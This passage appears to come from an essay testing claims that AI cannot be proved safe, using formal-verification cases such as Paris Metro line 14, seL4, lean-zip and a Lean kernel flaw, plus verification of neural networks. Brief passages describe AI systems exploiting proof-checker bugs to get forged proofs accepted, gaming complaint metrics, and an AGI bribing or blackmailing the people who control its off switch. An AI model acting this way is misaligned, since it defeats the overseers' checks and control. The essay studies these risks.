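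The claim about testing also holds, though Curiosity fits it less well. Its landing worked even though nobody had been able to test it in full, but engineers had spent years testing its parts and knew a great deal about Mars from earlier missions. On Ariane 5, the developers left out one realistic test, and the rocket failed because of a fault that test would have revealed.

### Why the examples are not a fair sample

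People remember these four spaceflights because something striking happened, so three successes among them does not mean that large systems work the first time in 75 per cent of cases. Governments appoint a board and publish its report when a rocket explodes, but nobody investigates guidance software that works. The Shuttle's bug is famous because it appeared on the day of the first launch. If the computers had started in step, as they usually would have, engineers might not have found the bug for years, if at all.

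People exaggerate successes too. The story of Buran's landing within 1.5 metres spread widely before anyone corrected it. Much of the evidence also comes from people who helped build the systems. Garman was frank about what had gone wrong, but Priss had a reputation to defend, and Holzmann was writing about methods he had helped introduce.

Other systems are never deployed, so they count as neither successes nor failures. Priss's organisation finished a control system for a Soviet lunar lander. The software passed almost all its ground tests, but the lander never flew to the Moon. Projects that go badly in testing are more likely to end this way, so the systems that are deployed look better than large software in general.

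All the successes also came from projects that could delay their launches. Hundreds of specialists worked on Buran's automatic landing for more than ten years. NASA put off the Shuttle's launch for two days because a backup would not start, and a computer stopped Buran's first countdown with less than a minute to go. These projects flew only after their managers judged them ready, so their record is a poor guide to how often software works when managers deploy it to keep up with competitors, whether or not they think it is ready.

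## Software proved correct and the errors found in it

In the 25 years after line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998, neither its builders nor its operator reported a bug in the safety software that the builders had proved correct. Line 14 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that every large program ships with bugs, though its strength depends on what such a proof covers.

### How a proof of a program works

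Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. For a small example, suppose that a metro track has numbered sections and that one train follows another along it. The rear train is in section p and the front train is in section q. The specification is that the rear train always stays behind the front one, so p < q. The code allows two moves:

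- The front train may move at any time, which adds 1 to q.
- The rear train may move only if p + 1 < q, which adds 1 to p.

Testers could run the trains for a while and watch for collisions, but they could never try every sequence of moves. A proof can cover all of them. Someone first has to work out the *proof obligations*, the statements that must be true for the program to be correct:

1. At the start, p < q.
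2. If p < q, then p < q + 1. (The front train's move is safe.)
3. If p < q and p + 1 < q, then p + 1 < q. (The rear train's move is safe.)

The first is true if the trains start in, for example, sections 1 and 5. The second is true because the front train's move only widens the gap, and the third because its conclusion is one of its own assumptions. The trains start in safe positions and no move can make them unsafe, so they stay safe however long they run. In *Formal Methods*, Abrial describes the same pattern of reasoning for the B method, which he invented and which line 14's builders used.

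If a programmer forgot the rear train's condition, the third obligation would become "if p < q, then p + 1 < q". That is false when p is 4 and q is 5, so the proof would fail and reveal the bug. De Gouw and de Boer's group found the bug in TimSort in much the same way.

Even after the proof succeeds, the front train could roll backwards and hit the one behind. The proof does not cover this because the code includes no backward movement. A program that never moved either train would also meet the specification.

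Real programs have thousands of proof obligations. Software proves most of them automatically, and people guide it through the rest. According to *Applying the B Method*, a project counts as correct only when every obligation has been proved, although the tool will also produce code from an unfinished project, with no guarantee.

### Why Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

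This is because a procedure that could determine whether any given program sorts lists correctly could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. For any program, we could write a new one that runs it, ignores the result and then sorts a list. The new program would sort correctly only if the original eventually stopped, so checking the new program would tell us whether the original stops.

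Rice's theorem applies to a single procedure that has to work on all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, as with the two trains. Programmers can also write a program so that it is easy to reason about, and rewrite any part they cannot prove correct. Line 14's safety code, for example, consists of tasks that each repeat every 350 milliseconds without interruption, which are far simpler to analyse than the 120 parallel tasks on the Curiosity rover. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for people who must judge a program that was not designed to be proved correct.

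### Line 14 of the Paris Metro

RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, turned to proof after safety problems with an earlier system, SACEM, which helps to control trains on the suburban line RER A. Bonvoisin (2016) recalled in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that SACEM had passed its validation tests when trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then modelled the code mathematically. According to Bonvoisin's slides for the same talk, they found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system carried passengers in 1989.

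RATP paid for the development of Atelier B, an industrial tool for the B method, and required its supplier, Matra Transport, to use the method for line 14. Engineers began with an abstract statement of what the safety software had to do and added detail in stages, proving each time that the new version agreed with the previous one. A program then translated the final version into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work.

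The proved part controls the running and stopping of trains and the opening of doors on the trains and platforms. Abrial says this was about a third of the whole program. The proved part had 27,800 proof obligations, and people had to guide the tool through only 8.1 per cent of them, or about 2,250. He estimates that this work took 7.1 person-months, assuming 15 proofs a day and not counting the time spent writing the specification and the models. The engineers did not test individual parts, only the system as a whole, which passed.

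Published figures for the size of the proved part differ. Abrial and *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) both give 86,000 lines of Ada, but Bonvoisin's slides give 150,000. The larger figure may belong to the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which was also built with the B method. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives about 150,000 lines for the shuttle's software, and Abrial gives 158,000. RATP may instead have counted differently, but 86,000 has better support. If that was a third of the program, about 170,000 lines were unproved.

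Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for reliability and safety, wrote in 2016 that line 14's software had never needed modification since the line opened. Lecomte and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, in later tests or in service. They work for CLEARSY, which develops and distributes Atelier B, and RATP had helped pay for the tool, so both organizations had reasons to present the project well. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes slightly weaker praise from an RATP manager, who said in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

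Other RATP accounts report more problems. *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14* (Dunant, 2008), a talk by the line's director, says that the system was working by 1997 but that adjustments continued until the opening. The trains did not always run smoothly during the trials, and most of the problems disappeared within days once former drivers joined the control room. RATP's *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012) adds that line 14 ran for six months without passengers before it opened, and that its reliability still had to improve afterwards.

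These accounts describe the trains and the automation as a whole, so the safety program itself may still have needed no changes. But they also show that RATP did not rely on proof alone. Line 14 is much stronger evidence against the defect claim than against the testing claim, because it went through months of realistic trials before carrying passengers.

RATP had more trouble later on line 1. Engineers again used the B method for the safety software, but the line was already busy and they had the equivalent of only one day for a full trial run. Driverless trains began carrying passengers in November 2011. Some stopped communicating or could no longer determine their position, and RATP installed a new version of the automation software in January 2012. RATP did not say whether the new version changed any proved code.

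Unmodified software may still have bugs that nothing has triggered. But line 14 was carrying 450,000 passengers a day by 2008, and a proof followed by that much use is better evidence than either alone. The original system has since been replaced, so its record is complete. According to Leroy (2025), in *Gérer un projet par les risques*, the line still used automatic-pilot computing from the 1990s when RATP extended it in 2020. A new automation system carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*. Siemens Mobility (2024) said the replacement would increase capacity and reliability.

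### A proved program that stopped in the wrong place

The company that praises line 14 also reports a failure. In *The Big Picture*, a set of slides about the B method, Lecomte (2021) describes a train controller that engineers rebuilt by working out what an older system of wired circuits did. They proved that all of the new software met its specification, but the specification was wrong, and the train could not stop precisely at stations. Lecomte credits line 14's success to the effort its builders put into the system as a whole, and says that fully proved software does not guarantee success by itself.

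Some missing requirements are hard to notice because they are so obvious. Abrial once read a huge requirements document for an aircraft alarm system that never mentioned that the system should not give false alarms. When he asked its writers about this, they answered that everybody knows that. A computer checking a proof can use only the requirements that someone has written down.

Writing a specification mathematically can expose such gaps before anyone writes the code. The Roissy shuttle's engineers adapted the requirements of a similar shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, which caused problems they discovered only while building the mathematical model. Ariane 5's developers also reused requirements from an earlier system, but they discovered the problem in flight.

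A specification also covers only the software. Lecomte and colleagues stress that engineers must consider how the hardware can fail before calling a system safe. Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) reported in *Météor* that Line 14's builders combined the B method with a special processor design. This design attaches check codes to the data so that the computer can detect many of its own errors.

### seL4: eleven person-years for 8,700 lines

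An operating system's kernel is the part with full control over the machine, so a bug there can defeat every other protection. Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C always behaves as its specification requires. Their proof was about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C.

The team spent about 2.2 person-years writing the seL4 kernel and about 20 on the proof. About 11 of those 20 were specific to seL4, and some of the other proof work went into general tools. Testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team tried to prove it correct, and the proof revealed 144 more. These counts suggest that ordinary testing had missed most of the kernel's bugs, although it had not yet gone through all the testing a commercial product would receive.

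Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly, that about 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were right, and that the hardware worked as described. Two members of the team and another researcher later checked the compiled machine code against the C for one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The hardware assumption has held up less well. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long operations take. Klein's proof does not cover timing, so such an attack could succeed without contradicting it.

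A non-profit foundation now maintains seL4 and its proofs, which cover several families of processor.

### CompCert and six years of computer time

Most of the evidence about proved software lacks a comparison, so it is hard to separate the effect of the proof from that of a careful team. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) came closer to a fair test in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

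"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no mistranslations in its proved stages, though they found many in the corresponding stages of the other compilers.

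They did find errors elsewhere in CompCert. Some were in the front end, which reads the C program and which nobody had yet proved correct. Another arose because CompCert's mathematical description of a PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number stored inside an instruction. CompCert's developers fixed these errors and extended the proof to more of the front end. A German company, AbsInt, now sells the compiler for safety-critical work.

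CompCert does fewer optimisations than its main rivals, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong. But that alone is very unlikely to explain why the bugs were missing from exactly the stages with proofs.

### Bugs at the edges of verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers have to agree on shared data even when machines crash or messages get lost. Testing such systems is hard because a bug may appear only when events happen in an unusual order. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved them correct.

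"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs, found by code review and testing, in three systems that had been proved correct. Some crashed servers or returned wrong answers to users. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs, which could report success for a program that had failed verification. None were in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, which are the hardest part to get right by testing.

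All three were research systems, and a company would probably have found many of the bugs in the connecting code through ordinary use. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing toolkit for these weak points that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Proof and testing worked well together here because testers knew which parts the proof had left out.

### lean-zip: proved by AI and attacked by AI

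In 2026 a team of ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, in a language called Lean and proved the new version, lean-zip, correct. People write both programs and proofs in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks the proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original data.

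The theorem is useful but narrower than it sounds. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, not files that an attacker has designed to cause trouble.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation because Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, might give up early if it knew the code had proofs. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours, they ran the code 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it.

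Two bugs caused the crashes. One was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which the agents had never proved correct. This code did not check the size an archive declared for its contents, so a 156-byte file could declare an enormous size and make the program run out of memory.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24. The 64-bit integers it used go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime then set aside only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of bug to take control of a program. This one affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

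The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own compiled code, whereas the original zlib has had such errors for decades. Nobody ran the same weekend's tests on zlib, but a hundred million runs without a memory error is impressive for code that AI agents wrote.

### The disputed findings in libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library that its maker advertises as formally verified. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reported that it produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. Some ARM processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses, and the code that replaced it, which nobody had verified, was wrong.

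Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes this incident and five further problems in libcrux and related libraries. Symbolic Software audits and writes cryptographic code, so it is partly a competitor of the maker, which it calls CE Labs. It accuses CE Labs of "verification theater" and of fixing the November bug without telling users.

Three of the five are plain errors. One library skipped a check that the published standard requires, so an attacker could force two parties to share a predictable secret. Its message counter also returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would make it reuse values that must never repeat. In another library, proved decryption code correctly reported a damaged message, but the unproved code around it then crashed the whole program.

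The other two are more debatable. Libcrux accepted two forms of the same digital signature, which Bitcoin forbids but the general standard allows. It also reduced the randomness of certain keys from 256 bits to 251. This departs from the standard, but Symbolic Software agrees that the keys are still secure.

Formal verification could have caught these bugs, although Symbolic Software argues that it is not designed to. Trying to prove that the code followed the standard would have exposed the missing check, and trying to prove that the counter never repeated would have exposed the other bug. The findings are much better evidence that the maker had proved too little of its code to justify its advertising than of a flaw in verification. Symbolic Software has also reported a wrong description of multiplication that did undermine the proofs for a common set of processor instructions.

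### A flaw in the proof checker

Every Lean proof depends on the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a checker that other programmers had written independently.

The disproof exploited a bug that Brossard (2026) explained in a security advisory on 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*. In some complicated definitions, the kernel failed to check that a command to extract part of an object suited that type of object. To save time, it also compared expressions by their hashes, short numbers calculated from their contents. Someone who constructed two different expressions with the same hash could make the kernel confuse their types, and then prove that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could "prove" that a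 faulty program was correct.

Another programmer traced the bug on 28 July. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day, and it reached the experimental nightly versions on 29 July. When Brossard published the advisory, no stable version included the fix yet.

The exploit required someone to write special code that ran while Lean was building the proof. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to do this by accident, and anyone who doubts an older proof can run it through the corrected kernel. The greater risk is an AI that will use any method to get a proof accepted. De Moura expects more such cases because, he said, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

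Lean's developers encourage people to write independent kernels, on the theory that one will catch another's mistakes. Nanoda's failure shows that this defence is limited, because separate programs can still share a weakness. Lipton's proposal to buy missile-defence software from different suppliers had the same problem.

### Where the errors were

The table groups the errors by location. Program code that the proof doesn't cover counts as unproved code, even if the proof relies on it. The trusted base includes the proof tools, the runtime and the mathematical descriptions of processors.

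| System | Specification | Unproved code | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train controller in Lecomte's slides | Could not stop precisely | None reported | None reported |
| CompCert, 2011 | None reported | Front end | Description of PowerPC |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 3 bugs | 11 bugs | 2 bugs |
| lean-zip, 2026 | None reported | Archive reader | Lean runtime |
| libcrux and related libraries, 2025–26 | None reported | 6 findings, 2 of them debatable | Description of multiplication |
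| Lean, 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Kernel |

No error appears under "proved code" because, strictly speaking, there cannot be one. If a program breaks a rule that someone has proved it obeys, the proof or one of its assumptions must be wrong. Most of the errors were in unproved code, which developers could in principle prove as well. Errors in the specification are harder to deal with, because a more thorough proof does not remove them.

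Whether Yampolskiy's first premise holds in these cases depends on what counts as the program. If the program is everything that has to work, from the specification down to the processor, none of these systems is a clear exception. The 86,000 lines of code for line 14 are probably an exception if a large component can be judged against its own specification. Even this narrower exception would mean that bugs are not an unavoidable result of size.

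### How AI changes the cost of proof

The labor required has been the main reason people prove so little software. The programs proved for line 14 and seL4 were far longer than any Parnas had seen proved by 1985, but the work per line differed greatly. Abrial calculated that guiding the proofs for line 14 took about a tenth of a person-month per thousand lines. The whole proof of seL4 took about 15 person-months per thousand lines. The figures do not measure quite the same work, and a kernel is much harder to reason about than a program that repeats a simple cycle.

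Since 2010 RATP has applied its own proof method to software that suppliers had already tested, and Bonvoisin says the method found unsafe bugs every time. He also estimates that replacing validation tests with proof cut total validation work by about a quarter.

AI is now making the proofs faster to write. In 2026 Lean's developers described a project by Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, to prove the correctness of a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts. With Claude's help, Sergey finished 39,000 lines of definitions and proofs in 27 working days, about a quarter of the five to six months estimated without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired proofs after changes, but people still had to supply the new ideas. At Microsoft, programmers are using Lean to verify a cryptographic library that they are rewriting, and one said the team was verifying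 code faster than it could write it.

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more code should be proved correct. AI also makes it easier to find the errors that remain, as the weekend attack on lean-zip showed, and to forge a proof if the checker has a flaw. But someone still has to decide what the program should do, which is far easier when the program runs a metro than when it is a superintelligent AI.

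## Whether proof can be extended to trained AI systems

A proof that a superintelligent AI was safe would answer Yudkowsky's strongest argument, that safe tests cannot show how an AI will behave once it is dangerous. A proof needs no trial run, and an AI cannot influence it by behaving well. But people can prove only what they can state exactly, and they know much less about a trained AI than about a program somebody wrote line by line.

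### What counts as a bug in a trained network

A neural network consists of a large table of learned numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies its inputs by those numbers and adds up the results. Programmers could prove that program correct, much as others did for the seL4 kernel. The proof would show that the computer does the arithmetic correctly, but it would show almost nothing about how the network behaves, because that depends on the numbers.

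Suppose a hospital trains a network to find tumours in scans, and nearly all its scans of cancer patients come from one machine. The network may learn to recognise the machine instead of the tumours. It would then score well at that hospital and badly elsewhere, even though every line of code was correct. A bug in a trained network is a learned tendency to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. They have no faulty line to correct, and the tendency may be spread across millions of numbers.

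*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of such bugs. Developers may train for the wrong goal, for example by rewarding a chatbot for answers that users like instead of true answers. Or the goal may be right but the network learns something else, as it did with the scans.

People agree on what a tumour detector should do, but they define the problem of controlling AI in many ways. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists more than thirty definitions, ranging from an AI "doing the right thing" to one whose actions match the plans that best satisfy a "human reward function", meaning a formula for what people value. Nobody has written that formula, so a proof checker would have nothing to check the AI against. Parnas made the same objection to missile defence. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a tic-tac-toe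 program, but the rules of that game fit in a few lines.

### The case for requiring proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful computers to run only software that comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. An AI could write the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be tiny, and one they mention has 300 lines. A small checker may still have a bug, as Lean's kernel did, but people have far less code to examine.

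They do not expect to prove much about large networks directly, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". They would use networks to discover methods, translate the methods into ordinary code, prove the code correct and run that code instead of the network.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success with a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that used the same method. Tegmark's group then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the network's training data. But addition has an exact, agreed definition, and a program extracted from a chatbot would have none. The proof would also cover only the extracted program, so people would have to run that program instead of the network.

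Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof exists that it will stay safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful and hostile AI may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs when the adversary is a superintelligence, but it does not show that an AI without a proof will fail. People may lack a proof only because nobody has found it yet, and a flaw causes harm only if something triggers it.

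### A self-driving car as an example

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, call their broader approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

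One of their examples is a self-driving car. To give it simple numbers, suppose a neural network is driving a car at 30 metres per second behind another car going at the same speed.

- **World model:** The car in front can slow down by at most 9 metres per second each second. The network's car can slow down by at least 6, and starts to brake within half a second of the car in front. Its distance sensor is accurate to within 2 metres.
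- **Safety specification:** The network's car never touches the car in front.
- **Verifier:** A car's braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its rate of slowing. The car in front needs at least 900/18 = 50 metres to stop. The network's car travels 15 metres before it brakes and another 900/12 = 75 metres while braking, 90 in all. It therefore needs a gap of 40 metres, or 42 on the sensor. The verifier has to prove that, for every possible sensor reading, the network keeps this gap while cruising and brakes fully in time. It then has to do the same for other speeds.

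If worn brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second each second, it needs a gap of 115 metres. The proof would still be valid, but the car could crash. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that checks the world model's assumptions during the drive and switches to a backup system when one fails. The monitor has to detect the worn brakes before the car needs them.

The specification doesn't define what a car looks like in a camera image, because nobody knows how to do that exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues see not needing this definition as an advantage of specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. But somebody still has to connect the camera's images to real cars, and the example avoids this problem by assuming an accurate distance sensor.

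They also give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of being safe. With a one in a million chance of error per hour, the guaranteed probability of safety over 100,000 hours is only about 90 per cent, even if the proof is perfect.

Correct behavior is much harder to specify for a chatbot than for a car. Its developers might require that it never give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. They could instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes. If they used something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, the AI might learn to prevent complaints without preventing harm.

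Some people object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate enough world models must be possible. That is a reasonable inference about what the AI would know. But people would need a model they could read and check, and it would have to cover everything the AI might do, whereas the AI needs only one plan that works.

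### What the British programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest test of this approach, a £59 million programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would help produce world models and proofs for uses such as balancing an electricity grid. He hoped this would persuade people to release powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

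In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would develop specialised AI because ordinary models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities he needed. The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools that help AI agents write proofs.

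ARIA says its 22 theory projects are developing mathematical languages for world models and specifications. A team working on medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain, and it is now trying to turn those models into products. Eight new cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting the code in Android phones.

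None of this guarantees that a general-purpose AI is safe. The programme has moved away from proving that AI is safe and towards using AI to prove that other software is, though it did so because AI advanced quickly and international agreement looked unlikely, not because anyone tried to prove such a system safe and failed.

### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. JPL used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software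 would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

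A commenter replied that Dickson was partly attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Their paper does propose this, but it also describes an AI that would judge whether the risk from any DNA sequence was below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal but weak against the first, because a machine can compare sequences with a list without simulating a body. But such a machine might not stop a superintelligence from designing a pathogen that was not on the list.

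Dickson also asks how users would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using over the internet. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a partial remedy that lets users check that a developer ran a declared safety filter when producing an answer, though they still have to decide whether the filter is any good.

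In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), another version of his paper, Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate enough in many ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. A more serious problem is that nobody has an accurate theory of how people will react to what an AI tells them.

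Yudkowsky says in *Irretrievability* that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, which is a stronger claim than Dickson's about the near future. He also says there that a statistical guarantee based on tests fails once conditions change, as they did when Mars Observer went into space. A proof can avoid this by covering every case in a stated range, but somebody has to choose a range that includes the cases that matter.

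Yudkowsky and the commenter who wanted at least a critical core proved correct could both be right, because proving that a core program meets its specification would not prove that the specification makes the whole AI safe. Another reader of the essay admitted confusing pessimists like Yudkowsky with the researchers who want provably safe AI.

### What tools can prove about networks today

Researchers can already prove some narrow properties of trained networks. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input cannot change the network's answer.

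Suppose a tiny network detects stop signs from the brightness of two pixels, a and b. It calculates 2a − b and reports a sign if the result is above 0.5. When a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the result is 0.9. If each brightness may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 0.6, when a is 0.5 and b is 0.4. The network will therefore report a sign for all of the infinitely many combinations in that range, and nobody has to test them individually.

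Larger networks pass numbers through many layers of simple units, and a typical unit is off, meaning it outputs zero, unless its input is positive. A tool can calculate a range for each layer from the range for the one before, but the calculated ranges tend to become wider than the true ones. If they become too wide to settle the question, the tool considers separately the cases where a particular unit is on and where it is off. With 20 undecided units, there could be 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. The best tools avoid checking most of them individually by ruling out many at once.

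Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest between seven verification tools on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers still call verifying neural networks an open problem.

One of the larger networks in the contest was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with about 138 million learned numbers. The tools could not necessarily prove every property they were given for it, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. Because the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, can analyse transformers, the type of network behind those models, the main obstacles are the models' size and the difficulty of deciding what to prove.

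Some tools can analyse a network together with a model of the machine it controls. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, can check whether a network keeps a car at a safe distance for a limited time, as in the motorway example. Ammann hopes to extend such proofs to larger systems with *neural certificates*. In one kind, an AI searches for a quantity that falls at every step until the machine settles, and a small program checks that the quantity always falls this way. This could work for an electricity grid, because engineers can define exactly when a grid is stable.

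Local robustness is a much weaker property than correctness, since a network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) found a similar gap in models that interpret brain signals, where a mathematically valid guarantee could fail to cover what users cared about. Local robustness is even harder to apply to language, because adding the word "not" to an instruction is a small change that should change the answer.

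### Proving the software around a model

Developers could prove the ordinary software that controls what the network can do, rather than the network itself. The success of Paris Metro line 14 is much more relevant to this approach, because access rules, like rules for trains, can be exact. Ammann points out that seL4 and other proved components withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA (2026) argues that proofs can eliminate whole classes of security flaws, which would leave defenders with fewer weaknesses to watch.

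*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Before an agent can act, a gate checks the action against rules written in Lean. The researchers tried the gate in 48 runs, in which an agent could use nine commands to read, move and delete files. They treated whether the gate stops a forbidden action as a separate question from whether someone can trick the agent into attempting one. The gate can therefore block forbidden actions even if the agent is badly misaligned.

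For example, a rule might forbid the agent to delete anything outside a certain folder. The agent could still delete the wrong file inside that folder, because the rule does not cover which files the user wants to keep. If developers tighten the rules, they prevent more harm but also more useful work.

Such proofs could be valuable even against a far more capable AI. Developers could try to prove that nothing an AI does to its own files can disable its off switch. That proof would rule out an accident like the update that cut off Viking 1, but it would not cover the people who have to use the switch. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people in such positions.

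## How often a bug becomes a catastrophe

If nobody can prove a general-purpose AI safe, it will probably have bugs, and the danger then depends largely on how likely any one of them is to be fatal. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he thought people had made every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. When Fridman objected that this is a long way from destroying civilisation, Yampolskiy answered that damage grows with what a system can do. That answer leaves open how likely a bug is to be fatal.

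Fridman later suggested that most bad outcomes would not involve death. People might live like animals in a zoo, or in drugged contentment. Yampolskiy worries about such outcomes too. They would still be catastrophes if people permanently lost control of their future.

Yampolskiy came closer to an argument about probability when Fridman asked whether people could foresee attacks by an AI and defend against them. He thought people could for a while but not indefinitely, because they would have to defend everything and "attackers only need to find one exploit". Ordinary software doesn't search for weak points in its own safeguards, so its record may make bugs seem less dangerous than they would be in a superintelligence.

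### Most bugs rarely cause a failure

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often defects in large programs caused trouble for customers. He wanted to know whether customers should install every correction in advance or wait until a defect affected them. The study is usually quoted for its finding that about a third of the defects would each cause a single customer a failure only once in around 5,000 years, on average.

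A small number of defects caused most of the trouble, and customers found them early. Adams concluded that, after some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer should correct most defects only when they appear, partly because corrections can introduce new defects.

A defect that rarely affects any one customer may still cause frequent failures across all of them. If 10,000 customers run a program, a defect with a mean time to failure of 5,000 years causes a failure somewhere about every six months. If a million copies of an AI were running, a defect with the same mean time to failure would cause a failure about every two days.

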